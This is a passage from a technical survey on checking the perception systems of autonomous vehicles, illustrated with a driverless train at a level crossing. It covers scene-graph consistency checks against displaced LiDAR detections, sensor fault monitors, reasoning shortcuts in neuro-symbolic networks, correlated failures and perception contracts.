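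Hallyburton and Pajic report displacements of over 40 m at which the overlap stays above 0.9. The corrupted data look ordinary because they contain the right number of vehicles with the right classes, and every LiDAR box has a matching box in the image. A rule about vehicle sizes would catch some of the larger errors. A van 2.5 m tall would need to be 3.4 m tall at 150 m, which is unusual, but only 2.8 m at 125 m, which is normal for a high-roof van.

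Hallyburton and Pajic focus mainly on deliberate tampering, though a software fault could produce similar data. They argue that a more robust LiDAR network would not solve the problem, because such networks are designed to recognise a shape equally well wherever it stands and would still identify a displaced van as a van.

### Building a graph from each sensor

For LiDAR, Hallyburton and Pajic use handwritten geometric rules. Each rule takes two boxes and tests one relation: in front of, left of, occluding (partly hiding), following, far from, close to or next to. At the level crossing, with the van at 110 m and the truck at 130 m, such rules could work as follows:

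- "In front of" compares the two ranges. Since 110 is less than 130, the software adds the edge "van in front of truck".
- "Occluding" tests whether the nearer box covers part of the farther one, as seen from the train. It does, so the software adds "van occluding truck".
- "Close to" compares the 20 m gap with a limit. If the limit is 10 m, the software adds nothing.

The software can leave out "truck behind van", because "van in front of truck" already implies it. An engineer can read and test each of these rules, but a wrong box produces wrong edges.

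The rules do not work on a camera image because it has no ranges to compare. Hallyburton and Pajic instead give the image to a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text, with the instruction "Build a scene graph from this image". The model returns edges in the same form, including "in front of". It has to infer depth from visual cues, such as the van hiding part of the truck.

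These inferences are not very reliable. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested three recent commercial models on computer-generated scenes in which a simple cue in the flat picture pointed to the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower when the cue was wrong, or 7 to 29 points lower after excluding two of the five relations, which complicated the comparison. Given the objects' ground coordinates and the definition of each relation, the models answered 99 to 100% of questions correctly. They can evidently apply "in front of" to known positions, but they make errors when working out positions from the picture.

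*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in eleven models from five families. Neither larger models nor extra training on spatial tasks removed it. The correct depth order was still recoverable from the models' internal representations of the two objects, even when the answer followed a misleading cue. Using that information better might therefore improve the graphs.

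At the crossing, the cues happen to give the right order, because the van hides part of the truck and the van's wheels are lower in the picture. If the road dipped beyond the crossing and the vehicles did not overlap, the truck's wheels could appear lower than the van's, and a model that relied on height in the picture would reverse the order. The check would then raise a false alarm about a correct LiDAR graph or accept one with the same mistake.

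The alternative to a general vision-language model is a specialised network such as EGTR, which detects objects and predicts their relations together. Its developers choose the possible relations in advance. A general model, by contrast, may output "beside" where the LiDAR rules use "next to", which complicates the comparison. Hallyburton and Pajic want to train specialised networks on driving data because general models are slow and need a lot of memory.

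### The three stages of NeuSPaPer

The first stage tests each sensor's graph separately against background knowledge. Some of this knowledge takes the form of strict constraints, such as the ROAD-R requirements that Hallyburton and Pajic cite. A constraint could reject a graph that places the van both in front of the truck and behind it. The rest comes from a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts such as "vans travel on roads". Software can convert these facts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and use them to score how plausible a new relation is. Like the Monash drone's physical rules, this stage misses any displacement that looks plausible, such as a van wrongly placed behind a truck.

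In the second stage, the software matches the van in one sensor's graph with the van in the other's, does the same for the truck, and then compares the edges between the two vehicles. If an edge has no counterpart, the software must decide whether noise or tampering explains the difference. It labels each object and relation as consistent or inconsistent. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, could learn to make this decision.

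The software then fuses the detections into one world model, giving less weight to those that the earlier stages flagged. The relations can also help match camera boxes to LiDAR boxes when one vehicle partly hides another.

Much of this remains a plan. Hallyburton and Pajic did not implement the test against background knowledge, and their comparison searches the graphs exhaustively for disagreements. They acknowledge that noisy or incomplete graphs can produce wrong conclusions. A missing edge is particularly ambiguous. If the camera graph does not contain "van in front of truck", the model may have classified the statement as false or just omitted it.

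### The feasibility study

The detailed test uses one scene from CARLA, a driving simulator. It contains a nearby car, a van and a bicycle at middle distance, and a distant truck. With correct data, the camera and LiDAR graphs agree. In the corrupted version, the LiDAR data place the van much farther away, but its projected box still matches the camera's. The van's relation to the truck differs between the two graphs, which exposes the error.

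The appendices add two scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from real roads. The displaced object is a pedestrian in one and a van in the other, and Hallyburton and Pajic again find contradictions between the graphs. The three selected scenes show that the method can work, but not how often it does, and the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate would be especially useful, given what Dan found about vision-language models.

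### The van at 150 m and at 125 m

The level crossing shows which errors the comparison can catch. Suppose that the camera graph is correct and that the LiDAR software places the truck correctly at 130 m:

| LiDAR range of the van | Nearer vehicle in the LiDAR graph | Nearer vehicle in the camera graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m (correct) | Van | Van | Agreement |
| 125 m | Van | Van | Agreement, despite a 15 m error |
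| 150 m | Truck | Van | Contradiction |

At 150 m the order reverses, and the comparison detects the error. The train can still stop in time if the comparison finishes within the half-second margin.

At 125 m the order is still correct, so the error goes undetected. A planner that relies on this range may brake too late, as with the van placed at 130 m earlier. The train would then need another 15 m to stop and would hit the van at √(2 × 0.7 × 15) = 4.6 m/s, or about 16 km/h.

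The order of the vehicles flips only if the error exceeds the real 20 m gap between them. This threshold depends on where the truck happens to be, not on the train's brakes. If the van were alone on the crossing, there would be no order to compare, and even a 40 m error could pass the check.

The error shrinks the gap between the van and the truck from 20 m to 5 m, so with a 10 m limit for "close to", the LiDAR graph would gain the edge "van close to truck". That edge would be hard to check against the camera graph, because the camera model would have to distinguish a 5 m gap from a 20 m gap at a distance of over 100 m, and the vehicles overlap in the picture either way.

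Fixed landmarks are more promising. If a signal post stands 115 m from the train, the van is in front of it in the image but behind it in the faulty LiDAR graph. The comparison would then catch any error over 5 m. Railway operators know where their posts are and could install more. The camera model would again limit this method. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) finds that, in small models, information about spatial relations, and even about whether an object is present, quickly becomes harder to recover as distance grows.

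### Comparing positions directly

If two sensors can each estimate the van's range, software can compare the numbers without turning them into relations. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a fault-diagnosis system built on this principle and applies it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo has separate detectors for camera, LiDAR and radar, and a fourth component that fuses their results.

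The monitor compares these four outputs in pairs. Each of the six pairs undergoes three tests, which makes 18 in total:

- The misdetection test fails if the two outputs contain different numbers of objects in the area that both sensors cover.
- The misposition test fails if the two positions of a matched object are at least 2.5 m apart.
- The misclassification test fails if a matched object has two different classes.

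The 15 m error that passed the graph comparison would fail the misposition test. Suppose the LiDAR places the van at 125 m, the radar at 110 m and the camera detector at 111 m. The radar and camera agree with each other but not with the LiDAR, so the simplest explanation is a LiDAR fault. A 40 m displacement would fail in the same way. Hallyburton and Pajic describe their method as the first to detect such displacements from a single vehicle. The misposition test is simpler and should also detect them if the vehicle has another reliable estimate of range, which radar can supply. A range estimated from a single image could easily be wrong by more than 2.5 m at this distance and cause false alarms.

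A failed test does not identify the faulty sensor, and the tests themselves make mistakes. Antonante and colleagues therefore link tests and possible faults in a diagnostic graph and search for the set of faults that best explains the results. In their basic probabilistic model, each test has some chance of noticing a fault and some chance of a false alarm. With illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.05 for both sensors, a test that compares them passes with these probabilities:

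- Neither sensor is faulty: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90
- One sensor is faulty: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095
- Both sensors are faulty: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The last figure depends on the faults being independent. If both sensors miss the same van, their outputs agree and the test passes. Antonante and colleagues recognise this and also analyse tests that may pass when everything they check is faulty. If such tests are otherwise perfect, the monitor can correctly identify any combination of up to three faults in their Apollo setup. The number rises to five if the tests never miss a fault, but there is no guarantee if a test may miss any fault.

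The idea comes from computer engineers, who have studied since the late 1960s how to find faulty processors by having them test each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier paper by Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, adapts their methods to perception systems.

### Results of the fault monitor

Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulator, on difficult scenes such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The probabilistic version was 93.30% accurate in judging whether each possible fault was present. Its precision was 85.22%, so about one in seven of the faults it reported was not real. Its recall was 67.12%, so it missed about a third of the real faults. Accuracy is probably so much higher than recall because most possible faults are absent at any given moment.

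A train that brakes for any fault only has to detect that something is wrong. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails was right about this 89.09% of the time, compared with 76.67% for the probabilistic version, which sometimes dismisses a failed test as a false alarm. The probabilistic version is more useful for a vehicle designed to keep driving on the sensors that still work.

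In another scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but neither the LiDAR nor the camera detected it. Because the sensors no longer disagreed, the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A monitor that kept the alarm active, or kept the deer in memory for a few seconds, would have avoided this gap in the alarm.

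Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came on average 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. That is more than enough time to stop a car at city speed, but the train covers 84 m in that time and needs 105 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

Some faults do not require an emergency stop. The follow-up paper *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) estimates how much more dangerous the vehicle's plan would be if the fault flagged by the monitor were real. For example, a 15 m error matters for a van on the track but hardly for one parked beside it. The paper does not test the complete monitor with a vehicle acting on its output.

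### Newer work on graphs

Some newer designs combine the two approaches. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) uses fixed calculations to align positions, sizes and speeds from camera, LiDAR and radar, and keeps the sensors' written scene summaries separate as additional context. This division seems sensible because it does not rely on a language model to judge distances. *KLDrive* (2026) describes a graph based on one detector's final decisions as fragile, so it collects candidate objects from several detectors before deciding which are real.

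*Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) checks the vehicle's behaviour against requirements that an engineer draws as small graphs, for instance that the vehicle starts braking once it is at most 20 m from a stationary obstacle. The monitor searches the current scene graph for the same pattern of objects and relations, then checks speeds and distances. The algorithm assumes that the pattern occurs at most once, so with two stationary vans on the crossing it might check only one. It also assumes that the scene graph is correct.

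That assumption is common. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) tests symbolic reasoning about driving scenes on human-annotated boxes, deliberately leaving out perception errors. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) uses temporal logic to search graphs of recorded drives for events such as an aggressive cut-in. For its main dataset, it uses annotated tracks and detailed maps.

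Graphs that represent uncertainty would help separate noise from real contradictions. *Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (2026) describes a system that tracks uncertainty about an object's position and extent, but not about whether the object exists or which observations belong to it. The survey *3D Scene Graphs* (2026) finds that researchers treat consistency almost entirely as a matter of geometry and rarely ask whether a graph's meaning stays consistent over time.

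Speranzon (2025) of Lockheed Martin describes a related gap in a talk, *Integrating Neuro-Symbolic Approaches in Autonomous Systems*. His team uses logical rules to train networks that build scene graphs, but removes the rules when the networks are deployed. He suggests keeping them as a runtime check, though how to do so is still an open question.

### Speed on vehicle hardware

Building a graph can be fast enough for the train's half-second margin. *GraphPilot* (2025) reports a median build time of about 40 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, but passing the full graph to a language model took up to 1.26 seconds. KLDrive, which is intended for offline use, took 1.26 seconds to answer a question on a workstation processor and 57 seconds on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles.

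Searching a finished graph takes almost no time. *Yggdrasil* (2026) finds the nearest object in about two microseconds, even on the smaller Jetson Orin Nano. Antonante and colleagues' probabilistic monitor needs less than a millisecond to diagnose a set of test results, although they measured this on a powerful desktop computer. At 40 km/h, the train travels the following distances during each step:

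| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-object search, *Yggdrasil* | 0.000002 s | 0.02 mm |
| Fault diagnosis, Antonante and colleagues | 0.0008 s | 9 mm |
| Building a graph, *GraphPilot* | 0.04 s | 0.4 m |
| Language model reading a full graph, *GraphPilot* | 1.26 s | 14 m |
| One question on a Jetson Orin, *KLDrive* | 57 s | 634 m |

The steps that involve a large model are the slow ones, which supports Hallyburton and Pajic's plan to replace it with a specialised network. *DSFlash* (2026) presents a fast network of this kind, but notes that few studies of graph generation report how fast their methods run.

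Comparing the graphs should be quick once the software has matched the objects. Even 50 objects form only 1,225 pairs, which a computer can check easily. Searching for a pattern without knowing which objects correspond is harder, and the time needed can grow extremely fast as the graph gets larger. Saxena and colleagues say this limits their method's use in a moving vehicle, and they have not yet tested it on automotive hardware.

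## When the symbols do not match the world

Label rules, temporal logic and graph comparisons all test symbols, not the crossing itself. Chiatti and colleagues argue that building symbolic reasoning into learned components makes it possible to place verifiable constraints on their output. To conclude that such constraints keep a train from hitting a van, an engineer needs four premises:

1. The symbols are correctly grounded, so that "van_1 is on the track" is true in the world model exactly when a van is on the track.
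2. The rules are true of real scenes, and complete enough to catch the dangerous errors.
3. The check does not fail in the same cases as the detector.
4. The check reveals a violation early enough for the train to stop.

The argument requires only a weaker version of the premise about grounding, in which most symbols are right and a wrong one usually conflicts with the others. If the premise were literally true, the check would have no errors to find.

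### Valid reasoning about an incomplete scene

Even the weaker version fails if an object has no symbol. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call this part of a "neural-symbolic-physical assurance gap". Software turns sensor data into neural output, neural output into symbols, and decisions about those symbols back into physical action. Each step can lose or distort information, so reasoning that is formally correct about the world model can still be wrong about the world. For example, the scene graph may omit a pedestrian, an uncertain relation may become a definite predicate, or the software may translate a symbolic action into the wrong physical coordinates.

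Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the rails, but the world model lists only a van and a truck waiting at the barrier. The planner's rule is that the train may proceed if no object is on the track. Neither listed vehicle is on the track, so the rule allows the train to proceed. The mistake is to treat "no listed object is on the track" as if it meant "no object is on the track". Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the record is false. It suits a timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but not the output of a detector that sometimes misses people.

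Turning an uncertain relation into a definite one causes a different error. If the software estimates a probability of 0.45 that the van's outline overlaps the track, and its threshold is 0.5, it records "not on the track". The planner then receives the same symbol it would if the probability were 0.001.

Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda without experiments, so they do not measure how often these errors occur. The best defence of symbols is that they make such errors easier to diagnose. A network that goes straight from images to braking can overlook the same pedestrian, but it gives a tester no list of objects to compare with the scene.

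### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also detect every object but attach its symbols to the wrong things. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on one way this happens, the reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives accurate answers that comply with its rules but has grounded its concepts incorrectly.

Their main example uses BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with the actions open to the driver. In a simplified version, the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Developers train the network only on the correct action and leave it to work out what "pedestrian" and "red light" look like. A network that swaps the two concepts behaves as follows:

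| On the road | Network's symbols | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop (correct) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop (correct) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) |

The network satisfies the rule and gets every action right. More images of the same kind would not reveal the swap, because the table already covers every combination.

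The swap becomes dangerous when developers reuse the network. Suppose they install it in a driverless ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out during an emergency, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. If the network can learn any mapping from real combinations to reported ones, and the training images cover all combinations, an answer that M combinations produce allows M^M mappings. Here three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go":

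- Mappings that give the right action: 3³ × 1¹ = 27
- Correct mapping: 1
- Shortcuts: 26

If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542. The full driving task has 20 concepts and four actions.

Four factors determine how many shortcuts a task allows: the rules, which may give the same answer for different combinations of concepts; the range of combinations in the training data; the loss, which may reward only the final answer; and the flexibility of the network. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that final answers alone are generally not enough to identify the correct concepts. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), the problem affects both reasoning layers and training penalties, so engineers cannot avoid it by choosing one over the other.

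*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a simpler kind of shortcut, in which a network can satisfy the rule "if it is a van, it is a vehicle" by never reporting a van. This is a particular risk when developers have few human labels and rely on the rules for most of the training signal. Rules also seemed most useful on ROAD-R under these conditions.

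### Do shortcuts matter if the car still stops?

Marconato and colleagues concede that shortcuts are harmless when the only goal is accurate answers that obey the rules. A car with swapped concepts still stops for pedestrians, as long as nobody changes its rules or reuses its network.

Assurance requires more than that. An engineer might want to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The proof has to use the network's "pedestrian" symbol, which in the swapped network stands for a red light, so it would only show that the car stops at red lights. The car's log would also be misleading, because it would give a red light as the reason for stopping in front of a person.

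A stronger reply is that many perception systems never learn their concepts this way. The ROAD-R detectors trained on boxes that people had labelled "pedestrian" or "red", so they are much less likely to swap one concept for another. Shortcuts are mainly a risk in designs that train networks and rules together with few labels for the concepts that link them. The deep integration that DARPA requested could carry this risk, depending on how much labelled data the developers use.

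### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the actions. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) call this the only sure general remedy, but note that such labels are seldom available. In the worst case, developers would have to label every combination of concepts, which for 20 yes-or-no concepts means about a million combinations (2²⁰).

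*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a version that uses prototypes and needs fewer labels. Developers label a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new image by its similarity to them. If the concepts form well-separated clusters in the network's internal representation, one labelled example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling.

Developers can also train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. In the two-concept example, they could add the ambulance's emergency rule, which requires a stop only for a pedestrian. "Red light only" now has its own pair of answers, stop normally and go in an emergency. The only cases that still share a pair are "pedestrian only" and "both", so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 2² − 1 = 3. The remaining three report the pedestrian correctly but misreport the light when a pedestrian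 is present, which changes neither decision.

An extra rule, such as one saying that red and green lights cannot both be on, can have a similar effect. A network that reports a pedestrian as a red light will break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears with a green light. But a junction can show red for one lane and green for another, so the rule has to refer to the light for the car's own lane.

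Separate networks for the traffic light and the road would remove all 26 shortcuts in the example, because neither network could respond to the other's object. In real images, however, the software must first find the light and the pedestrian, and it can make mistakes.

Results on driving images are discouraging. Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies, four of which researchers have tested on BDD-OIA:

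| Remedy | Removed all shortcuts in simpler tasks? | Removed all shortcuts on BDD-OIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for concepts | Yes, with digits and geometric shapes | No |
| Prototypes | Yes, with digits and geometric shapes | No |
| Concept labels inferred from the action and the rules | Yes, with digits | No |
| Penalty for using too few concept combinations | Not tested | No |

Removing every shortcut is a strict standard, and a remedy that does not meet it may still remove the dangerous ones. The table does not measure how often a car would confuse a pedestrian with something else. Marconato and colleagues also say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, although researchers have found many in benchmarks.

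Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that estimates how many there are. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, test whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. One requirement is that swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another, which the pedestrian and the red light violate. Meeting this requirement is not enough to rule out shortcuts, and no known method answers the full question quickly in every case. Takemura and colleagues' program can also repair a task by adding constraints until only the intended mapping remains, but someone still has to confirm that those constraints are true on the road.

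If shortcuts remain, the system can at least flag the concepts they affect. The bears method trains several networks, usually five to ten, to get the actions right while using different concepts. If half of them report a pedestrian and half a red light, each symbol gets a probability of 0.5, while "green light", on which they agree, keeps a high probability. If the software wrongly treats the two values as independent, it will calculate a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is present, even though every network's output was to stop. Without such methods, networks tend to have high confidence even in badly grounded concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that bears improved networks' ability to identify their doubtful concepts.

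### Real scenes that rules reject

Correct symbols do not help if the rule is wrong. The Monash drone's rule against cars high above the ground is usually sensible, but it fails when the drone flies over a car transporter, whose upper deck carries cars a few metres up.

Suppose a million car detections include 100 false ones high above the ground and one real car on a transporter. The rule discards all 101, and 99% of those discards are correct. But if the detector misses a transporter stuck on a level crossing, the car on top may be the only symbol for the obstacle, and the rule would delete the detection that should have stopped the train.

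Background knowledge can cause the same problem. "Vans travel on roads" is a reasonable assumption for a plausibility test, but a driver can turn onto the railway by mistake and get stuck well beyond the crossing. A system such as NeuSPaPer, which gives less weight to implausible detections, could discount the van even though it is blocking the line.

Loosening the rules reduces such rejections but lets more errors through. If the drone's height limit for cars rises to 4 m so that cars on transporters pass, a false car detection at 3 m passes too. It is safer to keep the strict rule but flag the car instead of deleting it, as with the inconsistent van labels. The train then brakes for a doubtful object on the track, but also makes some unnecessary stops.

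Rules also leave things out. Zheng and colleagues note that "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the operating conditions. The relevant knowledge is scattered across regulations, incident reports and unwritten expectations. They suggest language models could help turn this knowledge into formal rules, but warn that a well-formed rule can still omit an important exception.

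A rule can be useful even if the set of rules is incomplete. For example, a rule that no vehicle can be inside a wall catches some errors even if the engineers forgot other rules. When a test or an accident exposes a gap, they can add a rule and trace it to that event. These are good reasons to use rules, but they do not show that a scene is safe just because it breaks none of them.

### When the detector and the check fail together

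Two imperfect components can be very reliable together if they fail independently. For example, if a detector misses 1 object in 1,000 and a check misses 1 in 100 of those missed objects, both miss 1 object in 100,000.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as low sun, blinds the check to 10% of the objects that the detector misses. The check still misses 1 in 100 of the rest:

- Share of the detector's misses that the check also misses: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109
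- Joint failure rate: 0.001 × 0.109 = 0.000109, or about 1.1 in 10,000

The joint rate is almost 11 times higher, although the detector is no worse and the check is no worse in the cases without low sun. The result depends mainly on how often the cause is shared:

| Share of detector misses with a shared cause | Objects missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 10% | 109 |
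| 50% | 505 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Improving the check without removing the shared cause achieves little. Even if the check caught every miss that did not come from that cause, the figure in the 10% row would fall only from 109 to 100.

The bottom row describes a label rule that tests only the detector's current output, since a missed object leaves it nothing to test.

Adding a separate sensor can help detect perception errors, but different hardware does not guarantee independent failures. Radar does not depend on visible light, so low sun that blinds a camera should not affect it. A sensor mounted beside the crossing would share even less with the train's camera, since it would have its own viewpoint and power supply. Even so, developers may have trained both detectors on scenes without horse trailers, or an error in the shared clock may displace objects in both outputs. In the simulated deer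 crossing that Antonante and colleagues describe, the camera and the LiDAR missed the same animal, and the alarm stopped because their outputs agreed.

Engineers can measure the overlap only on objects that the detector has missed. A check that works on 99% of ordinary objects may do much worse on those. To show with 95% confidence that the check misses no more than 2% of them, it must catch every one in a sample of about 150. If the detector misses 1 object in 1,000, collecting that sample takes about 150,000 objects. The sample must also include low sun, fog and other conditions likely to make both the detector and the check fail, in realistic proportions, because testers can't use results from clear days to estimate how the check performs in fog.

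### Noticing a violation in time

Zheng and colleagues point out that software cannot monitor every property that engineers can specify. Some properties depend on facts that no sensor reveals, such as whether the detector has missed anything. Others depend on the future, such as whether a van will clear the crossing before the train arrives, and some take too long to compute. A monitor has to use substitutes, such as agreement with radar or the van's current speed, and these can be wrong.

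Computing time matters less if the train starts braking before the check has finished. A train with a margin of half a second cannot wait a full second to confirm a doubtful detection. The planner can instead apply the brakes at once and release them if the detection proves false, so the check uses none of that margin. A second of unnecessary braking at 0.7 m/s² slows the train by only 0.7 m/s, or 2.5 km/h.

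Early braking works less well for a car in traffic, as Uber's problem with false alarms shows. It also doesn't help when the check flags nothing, as with the pedestrian missing from the scene graph.

### "Unknown" values and symbols that carry uncertainty

Failing to detect a pedestrian is dangerous because the planner treats the lack of a detection as proof that the track is clear. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception components report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail or their uncertainty is too high. The predicate "the track is clear" could then be true, false or unknown, and the train would proceed only if it were true.

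The software needs positive evidence to report "true". It could, for example, require LiDAR returns from every metre of rail ahead. A van on the crossing hides the rails behind it, so that stretch becomes "unknown" and the train brakes, even if the detector fails to recognise the van. This check could catch objects that no rule mentions, including horse trailers and fallen trees. However, it might miss a thin or low object that leaves enough of the rails visible. Snow or a bend could also make the track "unknown" so often that the railway becomes unusable. DARPA raised the same objection to monitors that trigger the fallback controller too readily.

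The system can also keep each symbol's uncertainty instead of discarding it at a threshold. Zheng and colleagues want each symbol to carry its probability, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it is reliable. The planner can then weigh the possible outcomes. If hitting an obstacle is 10,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the train should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The van's 0.45 probability of being on the track is far above this limit, although a threshold of 0.5 would have recorded it as off the track.

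The conditions matter as much as the probability. Suppose that 1 crossing in 1,000 is obstructed and that the detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. After the detector reports nothing, the chance of an obstacle is about 1 in a million, and the train can proceed. If low sun makes the detector miss half of all obstacles, the chance after the same report is about 1 in 2,000, and the train should brake. A planner that receives only "no object detected" cannot distinguish the two cases.

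All of this depends on accurate probabilities, and a network's own confidence scores are often unreliable. Engineers can test the scores against past errors, or use conformal prediction to derive bounds from those errors, but the results apply only if future conditions resemble those in the data.

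## Bounding perception error and proving the whole system safe

A train can stop in time for a van ahead even if its perception system measures the distance inexactly, provided engineers know the largest possible error and make the train brake early enough to allow for it. To prove that the train will stop in time, they need a bound on the error, evidence that the bound holds, and a calculation of everything the train could do while the error stays within that bound.

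### Why engineers cannot model the camera image

A safety proof has to treat the path from sensor to brakes as a loop, because braking changes the train's position and therefore the next camera image. Engineers know how the brakes behave and wrote the controller, so they can describe this loop with equations, except for the step from the train's position to the camera image.

A camera's image of a van 110 m away depends on the van's paint, the angle of the sun, the wetness of the road and the dirt on the lens, so there is no single correct image. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) consider it impossible to formally characterise the set of images a camera could take of a given scene. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) had already concluded that it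 makes no sense to prove anything about the function that turns a scene into an image, because nobody knows all its inputs.

Approximate models exist. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that physics-based models leave out effects such as stray LiDAR reflections. A network trained to generate images can include such effects, but it is hard to verify and may not match the real world. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) take an approach between these two and bound how an image can change when the viewpoint shifts. They demonstrate this on benchmark control problems, which are much simpler than a railway.

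### Perception contracts

A perception contract leaves the image out. It relates the true state directly to the estimate:

estimated state = true state + error, where the error stays within a stated bound

For the van, the contract might be that the reported range is within 15 m of the true range, in daylight and without fog. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the idea. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract by two conditions:

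- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate falls within the bound.
- Correctness: the system stays safe if it receives any estimate within the bound.

If both conditions hold, the real system is safe. They are hard to meet together because a wide bound makes conformance easy but leaves the controller with estimates too vague to act on safely.

Software can prove correctness, which involves only the controller and the equations of motion. Proving conformance would require a formal description of which images belong to which scene, so engineers can only test it with images from the field and from simulators, as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge. Any such safety proof therefore shows only that the system is safe if the network's errors stay within the specified bound.

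### The contract at the level crossing

The train needs 105 m to stop. With an exact range, it could wait until the reported range fell to 105 m. With an error of up to 15 m, a report of 105 m could mean that the van is only 90 m away. The new limit works out as follows:

- Smallest true range at which braking can begin: 105 m
- Largest report possible at that range: 105 + 15 = 120 m
- Rule: brake as soon as the reported range is 120 m or less

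This allows for the LiDAR placing the van 15 m too far away, an error that the scene graphs did not reveal. The train now begins to brake when the true range is 105 m and just stops in time. If the software updates the range ten times a second, the train covers 1.1 m between updates, so a careful designer would raise the limit to just over 121 m.

As a result, some stops begin earlier than necessary. If the reported distance is 15 m too low, the train starts to brake 135 m from the van and stops 30 m short of it. This is harmless, so the contract could allow larger underestimates.

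The contract must also specify which moment the report describes. If a report is one second old, the train has moved 11.1 m since the measurement, which uses up most of the 15 m. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component's interface specify its units, coordinate system, period of validity and maximum delay.

If the detector misses a van, it reports no range for it, so a bound on the range error does not cover the miss. The contract needs a further clause, for example that the detector reports every vehicle on the track before the true range falls to 105 m. That clause is probably much harder to support with evidence than the bound on range error.

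### Finding a contract for a real network

Hsieh and colleagues set the bound on perception error according to how much error the controller can tolerate. For a simulated lane-keeping car, they fit a simple formula to the network's average estimate, widen the bound around it as far as safety allows, and then measure how often the network's estimates fall inside. Under some conditions over 90% did, but in parts of the state space the estimates did not match the bound well.

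Astorga and colleagues make the bound fit more closely. They begin with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control step preserves. Their first invariant required the lane-keeping car to always move closer to the centre line. A network's estimate is acceptable if the controller's reaction to it preserves the invariant. This allows a larger error in the middle of the lane than at the edge.

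The first invariant was too strict. When the car is almost on the centre line, a tiny perception error can make the line appear on the wrong side of the car, and the controller then steers slightly away from it. The team therefore applied the requirement only when the car is beyond a certain distance from the line, which still keeps the car in its lane.

The team then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the true and estimated values, to separate acceptable estimates from unacceptable ones. They used 24,144 simulated images and divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 of these, every training image led to an acceptable action, and with suitable settings the program found a contract for all 30. On new simulated drives, the contracts classified about 99.9% of estimates in those regions correctly, compared with 80 to 89% in the other ten. Those ten included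 positions near the edge of the road with the car facing away from the centre, where the network often failed.

A contract can also reveal an error that happens to do no harm. In one image, the network detected two lanes instead of three and placed the car in the wrong one. The mistake did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speed. Testing only at low speed would have missed the error, but the estimate violated the contract.

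### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

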